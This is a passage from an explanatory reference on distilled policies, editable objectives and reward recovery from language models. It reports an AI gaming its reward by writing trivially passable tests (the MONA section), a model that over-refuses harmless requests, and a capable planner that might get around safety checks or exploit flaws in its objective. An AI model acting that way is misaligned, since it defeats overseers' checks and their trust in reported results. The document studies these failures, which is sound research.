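If a network did contain a general search, people might be able to give it a new objective directly. The researcher John Wentworth proposes this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. The argument has two stated premises, and its last step relies on a third:

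1. The network has an internal concept for the target that people want, such as what the user intends.
2. The network has developed a general-purpose search that can pursue different targets.
3. Researchers can find both and connect them, so that the search pursues the new target effectively.

If all three hold, the method would remove any mismatch between the training objective and the mesa-objective, because people would set the mesa-objective themselves. Wentworth acknowledges that people would still need to choose a good target and considers the method too fragile to try on a superintelligence.

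The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that search is inefficient compared with heuristics. A network can examine only a small fraction of possible plans, so its success depends mainly on which plans it generates. If training has adapted those heuristics to one goal, changing the goal alone may not be enough. Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish. Its search could maximize the number of pawns instead of winning, but its methods for recognizing winning moves and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help.

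For example, suppose a network searches a corridor of squares numbered from −10 to 10, starting at 0. It uses A*, a standard algorithm that always examines the square with the lowest sum of distance traveled and estimated distance remaining. The goal was at 10, so the stored estimate for square x is 10 − x. If the goal moves to −10 but the estimate stays the same, the search examines every square from 0 to 10 before it tries any below 0. It finds the new goal on the 21st square, compared with the 11th if the estimate were correct. A network with time to examine only 15 squares would therefore not find it.

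Wentworth replied that a general search can generate its own heuristics by solving an easier version of the problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to any goal. In the corridor, the same method would replace 10 − x with the distance to −10. Many heuristics also depend more on the environment than on the goal. Wentworth added that a capable system would need to apply its search to many subproblems, so the search must already accept different targets. Researchers would change only the target of the outermost search, and the system would still set its own subgoals.

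Shah accepted that a network could have this structure, but still expected trained systems to be more specialized and to rely less on search. Other commenters disagreed about how much specialization matters. One argued that a retargeted system might be far less efficient than its competitors. Another replied that it could still be good enough, especially if people retargeted all the relevant systems.

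### How the experiments bear on each premise

The networks represent concepts that their tasks require, such as future moves, box routes and threats. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, similarly found 11 groups of activations that track the location of a piece of cheese in a maze. These findings give the first premise some support for simple targets, but they are little evidence about abstract ones such as a user's intentions, which none of the networks' tasks required them to represent.

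Support for the second premise is mixed. Leela's look-ahead depends on the pattern of squares and on whether checkmate is near, which fits Shah's expectation of specialized methods. The Sokoban network comes closer to a general search. Although it was trained only on 10×10 levels, Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40×40 level by strengthening the weights that extend paths. But those weights build routes between boxes and targets, so they probably wouldn't help with a different kind of goal, such as keeping the boxes apart.

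The third premise has the least support, because researchers have mostly edited plans rather than the criterion that selects them. In the 2024 Sokoban study, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the network to follow inferior plans. When they stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. The edit had changed the network's plan but not whatever made it select the better one.

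Mini and colleagues came closer to changing a goal. By modifying a single activation, they could steer which goal their maze network pursued. But they found that the network had several goals, which depended on context and were represented redundantly in many places. Being able to send the network to a new location doesn't show that people could add a penalty for long routes or make it avoid the cheese.

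A stricter test for an editable objective would have researchers change one stored criterion, predict the network's choices in many unfamiliar situations, and then let it act without further intervention. None of these experiments on Leela, Sokoban or maze networks has done this for a new objective.

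## Recovering an objective from a policy's behavior

Researchers who can't find an objective inside a network can still try to infer one from its choices. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a policy's behavior. If this worked reliably, engineers could distill a planner into a policy, discard the planner's evaluator and recover it from the policy's behavior when they needed it.

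### Many rewards fit the same behavior

An inverse method has to assume something about how the policy relates to its reward, for example that the policy always takes the best action. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that this assumption allows degenerate solutions. If the reward is zero or any other constant everywhere, all actions are equally good, so that reward fits any behavior.

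Many candidates remain even without the constants. Doubling every reward leaves the best actions unchanged. So does potential shaping, which takes any function Φ of the state and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s' into

R(s, a, s') + γ·Φ(s') − Φ(s),

where γ discounts later rewards. Over a whole trajectory, the Φ added on entering a state cancels the Φ subtracted on leaving it. Only the term for the starting state remains, and no action can affect that.

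*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows exactly which rewards remain indistinguishable given unlimited data of different kinds. An optimal policy reveals only which actions are best in each state, not how much worse the other actions are. Recorded trajectories reveal even less, because they contain little information about states the policy never visits.

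A policy that makes mistakes can reveal more about its objective than an optimal one. Suppose it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β·value), and the observer knows β. The observer can then infer from the frequency of each mistake how much value it loses, which fixes the scale of the reward. The observer still can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping or by a reallocation of reward among an action's possible next states that leaves the action's average reward unchanged.

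This ambiguity is often harmless in the original environment, where the same actions may be optimal under all the remaining rewards, but it becomes a problem when the environment changes.

### The price of effort in the cart example

The distilled cart controller from the start of this reference shows both what behavior reveals and what it hides. Its rule is u = −0.618x. Suppose we know that the cart moves according to x' = x + u and that the cost has the form q·x² + r·u². For an optimal rule u = −kx, the earlier solution gives

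r/q = (1 − k)/k².

With k = 0.618, the ratio of the effort weight to the distance weight is 1. The objective could be to minimize x² + u² or 1,000x² + 1,000u², since both produce the same movements. We can recover the weight on effort relative to distance, but not the absolute size of either weight.

The inferred ratio is correct only if the dynamics we assume are correct. If we wrongly believed that each push moved the cart half as far as it does, we would infer a ratio of 1.81.

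It also requires an accurate student. The imperfect student with a weight of −0.568 had an amortization gap of only half a percent, but the formula gives it a ratio of 1.34, an error of 34%. Near the optimum, the total cost barely changes with k, so a student can perform almost perfectly and still yield an inaccurate estimate of its objective.

Finally, we assumed the form of the cost. The alternative (x + u)² + u² penalizes the cart's distance after each push instead of before it. The two totals differ only by the square of the starting distance, so the best rule is again u = −0.618x. If the motor weakens and the cart moves according to x' = x + u/2, the best gain becomes 0.781 under the original cost and 0.667 under the alternative formula. We can't determine which cost to use by watching the cart with its old motor.

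Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger version of this result for rewards that may depend on the next state. We can choose any value for each action affected by a change in dynamics, and some reward consistent with the old behavior will assign those values.

### When log-probabilities reveal the reward

Language models offer a more favorable case, because developers often train them to maximize reward minus a KL penalty. As shown earlier, the best policy for prompt x is then the reference policy tilted toward high rewards:

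π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β·log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x).

Rafailov and colleagues used this identity in 2023 to create direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the full derivation. Nobody can compute Z(x) directly, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt. It cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. DPO models the probability that a person prefers one answer as a function of this difference, and minimizes

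−log σ(β·ρ_preferred − β·ρ_rejected),

where ρ is an answer's log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), and σ converts the difference into a probability. Lambert notes that people often misunderstand DPO as training only a policy, when it also fits a reward model, using the same weights for both.

The table applies the identity to three answers with β = 1. The last two columns show a student that has learned the policy imperfectly.

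| Answer | Reference | Reward | Best policy | Log-ratio | Student | Student's log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.433 | −0.143 | 0.433 | −0.144 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.096 | −1.143 | 0.050 | −1.792 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.471 | 0.857 | 0.517 | 0.950 |

For the best policy, the log-ratios differ by exactly as much as the rewards. The third answer is 1 above the first, which is 1 above the second. Adding log Z, which is 1.143 here, would restore the original rewards. Without that constant, we can't tell whether a good answer to one prompt has a higher reward than a good answer to another. Without β, we also can't recover the scale of the rewards.

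The student's log-ratios put the first answer 1.65 above the second instead of 1. Yet the student scores 1.128 on the penalized objective, 1.3% below the optimum of 1.143. As with the cart, the amortization gap is small but the error in the recovered objective is large. The log-ratio depends on relative error, so roughly halving the probability of an unlikely answer changes its log-ratio a lot but its contribution to the score very little.

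### Why trained networks break the identity

The identity assumes that the policy can set the probability of every answer independently. Gopalan (2025), in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, points out that a reward function must score every possible response to every possible prompt, and that is far more scores than several billion weights can set independently.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows the consequences with a small example. A student has one weight, θ, and gives three answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It can't make the first answer more likely relative to the third without making the second less likely. The reference policy gives all three answers the same probability, and the answers' true rewards are 1, 2 and 0.

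Suppose nearly all the preference data compare the first answer with the third. DPO then fits only that difference. With β = 1, θ becomes 1, and the log-ratios give rewards of 1, −1 and 0, up to a constant. The second answer, which is the best, therefore gets the lowest reward. The student produces it only 9% of the time, and its average true reward falls from 1 to 0.85. If most of the data compared the first answer with the second, the student would favor the second. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO generally finds the closest reward that the network can express, and that the mix of comparisons determines which reward counts as closest.

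Training on the true reward would improve this student's policy, but it wouldn't make the reward recoverable. When the KL penalty is strong, the best θ depends almost entirely on the difference between the first two rewards. The log-ratios are then −0.5, 0.5 and 0. The second answer is correctly 1 above the first, but the third falls between them, although it is the worst of the three. Gopalan and colleagues prove that many different rewards can lead a limited policy to the same weights. Their improved version of DPO adds temporary variables that absorb the part of the reward the network can't express. The resulting policy is better, but its log-ratios still don't contain that part.

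Stopping training early causes similar errors. The log-ratios then reflect how much each probability had changed by that point, and the probabilities of answers that rarely came up in training may have hardly changed at all.

An observer may also lack the reference policy and use the finished model's log-probabilities alone. In the three-answer example, this would shrink the third answer's advantage over the first from 1 to 0.08, because the reference rarely gave the third answer. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes a "triviality" bias that arises in text generation when a model's log-probabilities serve as the reward, and corrects for it by comparing a specialist model with a generalist one. But a student trained from scratch to copy a planner may have no meaningful reference policy to compare with.

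Even with a reference, log-ratios can depend too much on wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared log-ratio models with reward models that have a separate output for the score, training both types on the same preferences and starting from the same six language models. The log-ratio models were usually less accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Raising the log-ratio of one response can even lower that of another response with the same meaning.

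Log-ratios can also reveal what a model has learned when samples of its output do not. Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer valid Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a graph once and return to the start. Its log-ratios distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new graphs, but the model did not generate any valid routes. A log-ratio compares a route's probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference model, so valid routes can have higher log-ratios than invalid ones and still be too unlikely to appear in the trained model's answers.

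### Any policy yields a reward

The log-ratio formula returns numbers for any pair of policies, including policies not trained on a reward. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) recovers token-by-token rewards from language models trained only to imitate demonstrations. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related result that derives a reward from any model trained to predict the next token, if its training data came from near-optimal experts.

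A recovered reward describes the policy's behavior. It doesn't show that the network represents an objective or uses one to choose actions. If the network was cloned from a planner, the recovered reward may resemble the planner's objective because the planner optimized that objective, even if the network only maps situations to actions.

### Rewards extracted from language models

Researchers have tested reward recovery on language models whose training rewards they knew. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to avoid toxic text. They fitted a reward that scored non-toxic outputs from the trained models above toxic outputs from the originals. The recovered reward classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger.

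These results make the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose the contrasting examples by toxicity, the property the method was supposed to recover. The recovered rewards also classified toxicity slightly better than the original reward did, so their high accuracy doesn't mean they closely match it. Among 60 rewards saved during one fitting run, several performed about equally well, but some of these mainly penalized toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text.

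Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimated a distribution of plausible rewards instead of a single one. They updated it in five rounds, each with new pairs of outputs from a model before and after training. In one test, the five-round method narrowed the distribution far more than a single round of fitting, although accuracy was about the same, at 75.2% and 76.0%. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how well the data constrain the reward.

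Bou and colleagues trained new models on the recovered rewards. A model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original reward did, and the text stayed coherent.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, needed only samples from the original and trained models, not their probabilities. They showed a reward network one response from the trained model and four from the original, and taught it to pick out the trained model's response. With enough data and capacity, the network's scores approach the log-ratios in the DPO identity, plus a constant for each prompt. They tested the method on models trained with five different reward models.

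| Experiment | Trained models | Accuracy of the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues, toxicity | 70 and 410 million parameters | 84.2% and 88.5% of sentences |
| Bou and colleagues, toxicity | 1 and 8 billion | 75.2% and 77.3% of pairs |
| Bou and colleagues, helpfulness | 1 and 8 billion | 72.5% and 72.9% of pairs |
| Beigi and colleagues, five rewards | 7 billion | 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs |

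Guessing would score 50% on each test, but the tests differ too much to rank the methods. Beigi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of recovery, because they compared the recovered reward's preferences with the original's. New models trained on the recovered rewards also behaved much like the models under study. A language model acting as judge preferred the new models' answers in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality.

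All three experiments used models trained on a known reward with a KL penalty, and the original model was available for comparison. Even under these near-ideal conditions, the recovered rewards disagreed with the training reward or the expected preference on roughly one in eight to one in four pairs. A robot controller cloned from an optimizer could be harder to interpret, since it may have no reference policy and may rarely show what it would do in unusual states.

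A recovered reward can also be as hard to read as the policy. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using a language model to write candidate rewards as code and an evolutionary search to improve them. People can inspect the resulting program, although other programs may explain the same behavior.

### Editing a recovered reward

Changing a recovered reward does not change the policy. If we change the effort penalty in our formula for the cart, its network behaves as before until we retrain it or use the edited reward in a new search.

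Beigi and colleagues recovered a reward from a language model, split it into features, and used a small set of known failures to find the features responsible for unwanted behavior. In a model that refused too many harmless requests, they found 19 such features, including stock refusals and hedging phrases. They removed or penalized these features in the reward and tested four ways of applying the correction. Three used reinforcement learning, and the fourth fine-tuned the model on best-of-n answers selected using the corrected reward.

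The most effective version reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. The recovered reward was useful because the researchers could edit it, but all four methods required retraining the policy before the edit had any effect.

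## Does losing the separate objective matter?

The claim that distillation makes a system less safe by removing its separate objective depends on four premises:

1. The original system had an objective that people could read and change.
2. The deployed policy has no such part.
3. Nobody can restore the part cheaply.
4. Without it, the system is less safe.

Whether a system fits the first three depends on how engineers built it and what they deploy alongside the policy. AI safety researchers disagree about the fourth.

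### Objectives in the original system

A hand-written cost function, like the quadrotor's, fits the claim best because engineers can read and change it.

In a chess engine with a value network, the objective is only partly separate. Suppose a tournament starts to award 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, instead of 1, 0.5 and 0. Engineers can change the scores of finished games in a few lines of code, but the value network learned to predict results under the old scoring. If the network outputs a single number, 0.5 could mean a certain draw, now worth 1 point, or an even chance of winning and losing, now worth 1.5 points on average. A network that predicted wins, draws and losses separately would avoid this problem, although its predictions would still assume that players valued draws as they did under the old scoring.

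Some planners also have parts that are harder to interpret than their names suggest. MuZero includes a "dynamics" network, which seems to predict how each move changes the game. Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the nonprofit Ought, point out in *The spectrum* (2022) that training adjusts this network together with the others to produce high rewards. Its predicted states therefore need not mean anything to a person.

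The claim hardly applies to chain of thought, because a reasoning trace contains no separate scoring rule that engineers could replace. A language model's written instructions are closer to an editable objective. Training written reasoning into the weights leaves those instructions in place, but context distillation moves the instructions themselves into the weights. A developer who later wants to change one must then retrain the model or add a new instruction that contradicts the old one.

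### What remains in the deployed policy

A policy that maps states directly to actions has no separate evaluator. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) distinguishes what such a policy learns from the planning that a new task requires. But it notes that a flexible enough network, trained on enough data to cover every possible task, could in principle learn the best response to each. Engineers can get closer to this by giving the policy its goal as an input, as GCImOpt does.

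*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) also keeps a model of consequences. Its controller receives recent camera images and an image of the goal, then proposes a plan of five blocks of actions. A world model, kept fixed during training, predicts the result of each block. The controller uses these predictions and their distances from the goal to revise the whole plan. After three revisions, it carries out the first block and plans again.

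The controller makes 20 predictions per plan, compared with 45,000 for the search it replaces. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, the controller succeeded in 94% of attempts and the search in 34%, and the controller was 36 times faster. When both carried out five blocks of actions before planning again, their success rates were about equal, at 88% and 90%, and the controller was seven times faster.

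Users can change the goal by supplying a different image, but the rest of the objective is in the weights. Bansal and colleagues found that if training rewards plans for reaching the goal at the end of the horizon, the controller may keep approaching the goal without arriving, because each new plan restarts the horizon. They solved this by changing the training loss to reward plans that reach the goal on time and stay there. Fixing the same fault in a deployed controller would require retraining it. Replacing the distance with another score wouldn't be enough, because the controller revises its plans using a learned rule that has only ever received distances, rather than simply choosing the plan with the best score.

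Chess networks that predict action-values also keep part of an evaluator, as do robots with safety filters. Engineers can override a predicted value or change a safety limit, but the networks still reflect the objective they were trained on.

### A prohibition that takes effect today

Suppose a drone delivers packages from a depot to a customer 10 kilometers to the east. This morning, a wildfire closes a rectangle of airspace between 4 and 6 kilometers east of the depot, extending 2 kilometers on either side of the direct route.

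A planner that searches the whole route needs only one new constraint. Its next plan goes around the rectangle, which lengthens the trip to 10.9 kilometers.

Another planner searches 1 kilometer ahead and chooses the path that ends closest to the customer, using remaining distances estimated by a network trained before the fire. The new constraint rules out paths through the closed area. But when the drone reaches the middle of the rectangle's near edge, every permitted move increases the estimated distance, so the drone hovers there. If the planner searched 3 kilometers ahead, it would find paths around the corner that end closer to the customer.

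| System | What engineers can change today | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that searches the whole route | The constraint | Flies around the area |
| Planner with a 1-kilometer horizon and old estimates | The constraint | Stays out but hovers at the edge |
| Policy with a goal as input | The goal, by adding stops along a detour | Flies around, if it keeps to the expected path between stops |
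| Policy with a safety filter | The filter's boundary | Stays out but may hover at the edge |
| Policy alone | Nothing | Has to stay on the ground |

The policy's developers may still have the original planner. They can switch back to it if the drone's computer is fast enough and its sensors provide the information the cost function needs. A customer who received only the trained network doesn't have this option.

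Retraining would probably miss the deadline. Even with 1,000 processor cores, computing the training data for Hose and colleagues' Mini Wheelbot would take about three and a half days. Tuning without retraining would be faster, but it would work only if the engineers had included closed areas among the adjustable parameters. Nobody has shown that retargeting a search inside a network works reliably. A reward inferred from the policy's behavior would be ambiguous, and correcting it wouldn't change the policy.

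A less precise ban, such as a rule that drones must not frighten farm animals, would reduce the planner's advantage. The planner could not follow this ban either until someone expressed it as a quantity the planner can predict, such as the noise level near a herd, and gave the drone a way to find the animals. A language model could receive the ban as a sentence, but the sentence's effect on the model's behavior would be harder to predict than the effect of a boundary drawn on a map.

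### The case for amortized policies

Some AI safety researchers think amortized policies are likely to be safer than planners, even if people can't edit the policies' objectives. Given more computing power, a planner can find plans unlike any it has produced before. If its objective contains a mistake, the planner may exploit that mistake in ways nobody anticipated. An amortized policy generalizes from recorded solutions. More computation in training makes it match the distribution of those solutions more closely, so if harmful actions are rare in the data, a better-trained policy should also choose them rarely. The main danger is misgeneralization, or bad behavior in situations unlike the training data. Developers can influence the policy's behavior through their choice of data as well as through the reward.

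The argument is strongest when the data come from people who behave safely. A policy trained on a planner's data may learn to repeat plans that exploited mistakes in the objective. Expert iteration also uses computation to produce new data, so the policy's behavior can become very different from what it was at the start. With enough rounds, the policy could learn the unexpected strategies that a more powerful planner would find.

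Familiar actions can also have unfamiliar consequences. Continuing at normal speed is ordinary for a car, but disastrous if the bridge ahead has collapsed. Scaling laws, which predict how a network's error falls with more training, offer limited reassurance about such cases because researchers usually measure them on data similar to the training data.

The researchers who make this argument grant that a policy might contain a learned optimizer. They think a powerful one is hard to build within a fixed number of layers without loops, but that reason would be weaker for a model with recurrent depth, which OpenAI's Astra reportedly has. Developers can also put a policy inside a new planner, where the policy proposes actions and the planner evaluates them. The complete system might then behave in unfamiliar ways even if the policy stays close to its training data.

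### The case for a stated objective

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argues for explicit objectives in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Unexpected conditions can make a preprogrammed behavior useless, whereas a system that plans can look for another way to meet its objective. LeCun is describing behavior that engineers program by hand, but a distilled policy has a similar weakness wherever it fails to generalize.

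A written objective also lets people check what a system is optimizing for. In the maze example from Hubinger and colleagues, a policy that had learned to reach red things would look correct until the doors changed color. If a planner's written objective contained the same mistake, an engineer could find it by reading the code.

People can also check a planner's plans before it acts. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* suggests rejecting any plan predicted to lead to a catastrophe. A direct policy produces only the next action, so a checker would need its own model to predict what follows. The essay warns that a sufficiently capable planner might learn to get around such checks, and that training the parts together could lead the world model to develop a policy of its own. Some commenters doubted that dividing a system into labeled parts would make it much easier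 to understand.

Engineers who find a mistake in a planner's objective can correct it in one place, but they may not know what to write instead. Steve Byrnes, who works on AI safety, makes this objection in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He imagines a cost function that includes a network trained on people's ratings of video frames, such as whether nearby humans seem joyful. An AI could get excellent scores by keeping people constantly supplied with heroin, or by making videos with strange textures that the network wrongly rates as joyful.

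A planner makes such errors more likely to matter because it searches for whatever scores best, including situations the network misjudges. The same problem affects the network that estimates future costs. Fixing one error doesn't stop the planner from finding others, and Byrnes notes that researchers don't know how to make networks reliable on inputs an optimizer selects to exploit them. Being able to correct the objective in one place is therefore an advantage for a rule such as a no-fly zone, but much less of one for a goal such as human well-being.

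### LeCun's two modes

The system that LeCun proposes distills its own plans but keeps the evaluator. Its cost module scores a state s as

C(s) = Σ u_i·IC_i(s) + Σ v_j·TC_j(s).

The intrinsic costs, IC, are fixed and cover conditions such as extreme heat or a low battery. The trainable costs, TC, are the outputs of a critic, a network that predicts future intrinsic costs. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights u and v for the current task.

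In Mode 2, the system plans by model predictive control, using a learned world model and the cost module. In Mode 1, a policy distilled from those plans chooses the action directly. LeCun describes the resulting skills as "compiled" into the policy. The system has only one world model, so it can plan for only one complex task at a time, but it can run several policies at once.

The cost module doesn't affect the choice of action in Mode 1, but it still records the cost of the current state. Engineers could use these records to detect when a compiled skill is performing badly and switch the system back to Mode 2, where the policy can supply a first guess for the planner.

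In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The lecture describes guardrail costs that apply to every predicted state in a plan. Mode 1 acts without a plan, so these costs can't rule out an action beforehand. A compiled skill may imitate plans that satisfied the guardrails, but an imitation error could still violate them. A run-time filter could reduce this risk.

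LeCun wants the intrinsic costs to be immune to both learning and outside changes, to prevent a drift toward bad behavior. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) says these costs can include penalties for violating hard-coded constraints. If a drone already had a penalty for entering closed airspace, it could obey the wildfire ban as soon as it received a new map. But the critic might have to learn a new kind of prohibition. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, compare changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people. As a trained network, the critic would need time to learn the new rule, and people could not easily read what it had learned.

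### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification applies AlphaGo Zero's training loop to tasks for which nobody can write a good reward function. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) describes a policy A that learns to predict the decisions of a stronger system built from many calls to A. For example, the stronger system might divide a question into parts, use A to answer each one, and combine the answers. A then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the improved A makes the next version of the system stronger.

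In iterated amplification, a person can direct several copies of a model, A. To act as a personal assistant, the person might have one copy schedule a meeting, another order lunch and a third check the budget. The next version of A learns to do what the person and the copies did together. OpenAI explains that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, whereas iterated amplification builds one.

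There is no separate objective to lose in this case. Safety depends on whether amplification and distillation both preserve alignment, meaning the system keeps trying to do what people want. Christiano thinks that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but that letting an aligned policy think for longer might.

Distillation could introduce errors that later rounds build on. If each round had a 99% chance of preserving alignment, independently of the others, the chance of preserving it through 50 rounds would be about 61%. The person directing the process might notice and correct some errors, but would rely on copies of the same faulty policy for help. AlphaGo Zero has a more dependable source of correction, because the rules of Go determine the winner of every training game.

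How the student is trained also matters. Training it to imitate the stronger system's answers gives it little incentive to find new strategies, but training it to maximize the stronger system's ratings might lead it to answers that the system mistakenly rates highly.

In the comments on the post, one reader called safe distillation the hardest part of the proposal. Another suggested adversarial training, formal verification and methods for looking inside networks as possible solutions. The first reader doubted that developers could use such safeguards and still keep up with less careful competitors, and gave a 30% chance that building a general AI this way would take at most ten times as long as building one without safety restrictions.

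### Supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun want to keep AI systems divided into parts with jobs people understand. They contrast supervising outcomes (training a system on its final results) with supervising process (judging whether each step makes sense). A system asked whether iron supplements are helpful might use one part to search for studies, another to check whether each was a randomized trial, and another to summarize those that pass.

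Developers could distill each part into its own neural network. People might not understand how a network works inside, but they would know what it was supposed to do and could test or replace it separately. If they decided to exclude studies with fewer than 100 participants, they could change only the step that selects studies.

Stuhlmüller and Byun favor this approach because it can work for tasks such as long-term forecasting, where results may take decades to arrive, and because it avoids rewarding a system for gaming a measure of success. But developers can almost always improve a system's score on a chosen measure by training all the parts together, after which the parts may no longer do their original jobs. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way have replaced more structured ones and perform much better.

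Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a related method for reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. MONA trains each action on

r = r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without observing the action's actual consequences.

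In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point, and the code then earns 1 point on easy tests but 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors easy tests, because they bring the total to 2 points instead of 1.6. MONA doesn't give the test-writing step any credit for the later code, so easy tests have no advantage.

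In the experiment, the model given ordinary training learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward, but its code did much better on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept separate.

MONA removes the incentive to learn multi-step strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee, but the trained model is still a policy without an editable objective. Distilling an outcome-driven search doesn't protect against these strategies, because the student learns the search's strategies whether or not anyone understands them.

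This protection can also discourage good strategies that are hard to recognize. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, top players at first thought move 37 was a mistake, but later considered it brilliant. An overseer who judged the move beforehand might have discouraged it. MONA also doesn't stop a model from getting a high reward with a single bad action, such as telling users what they want to hear. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they considered the risks still limited.
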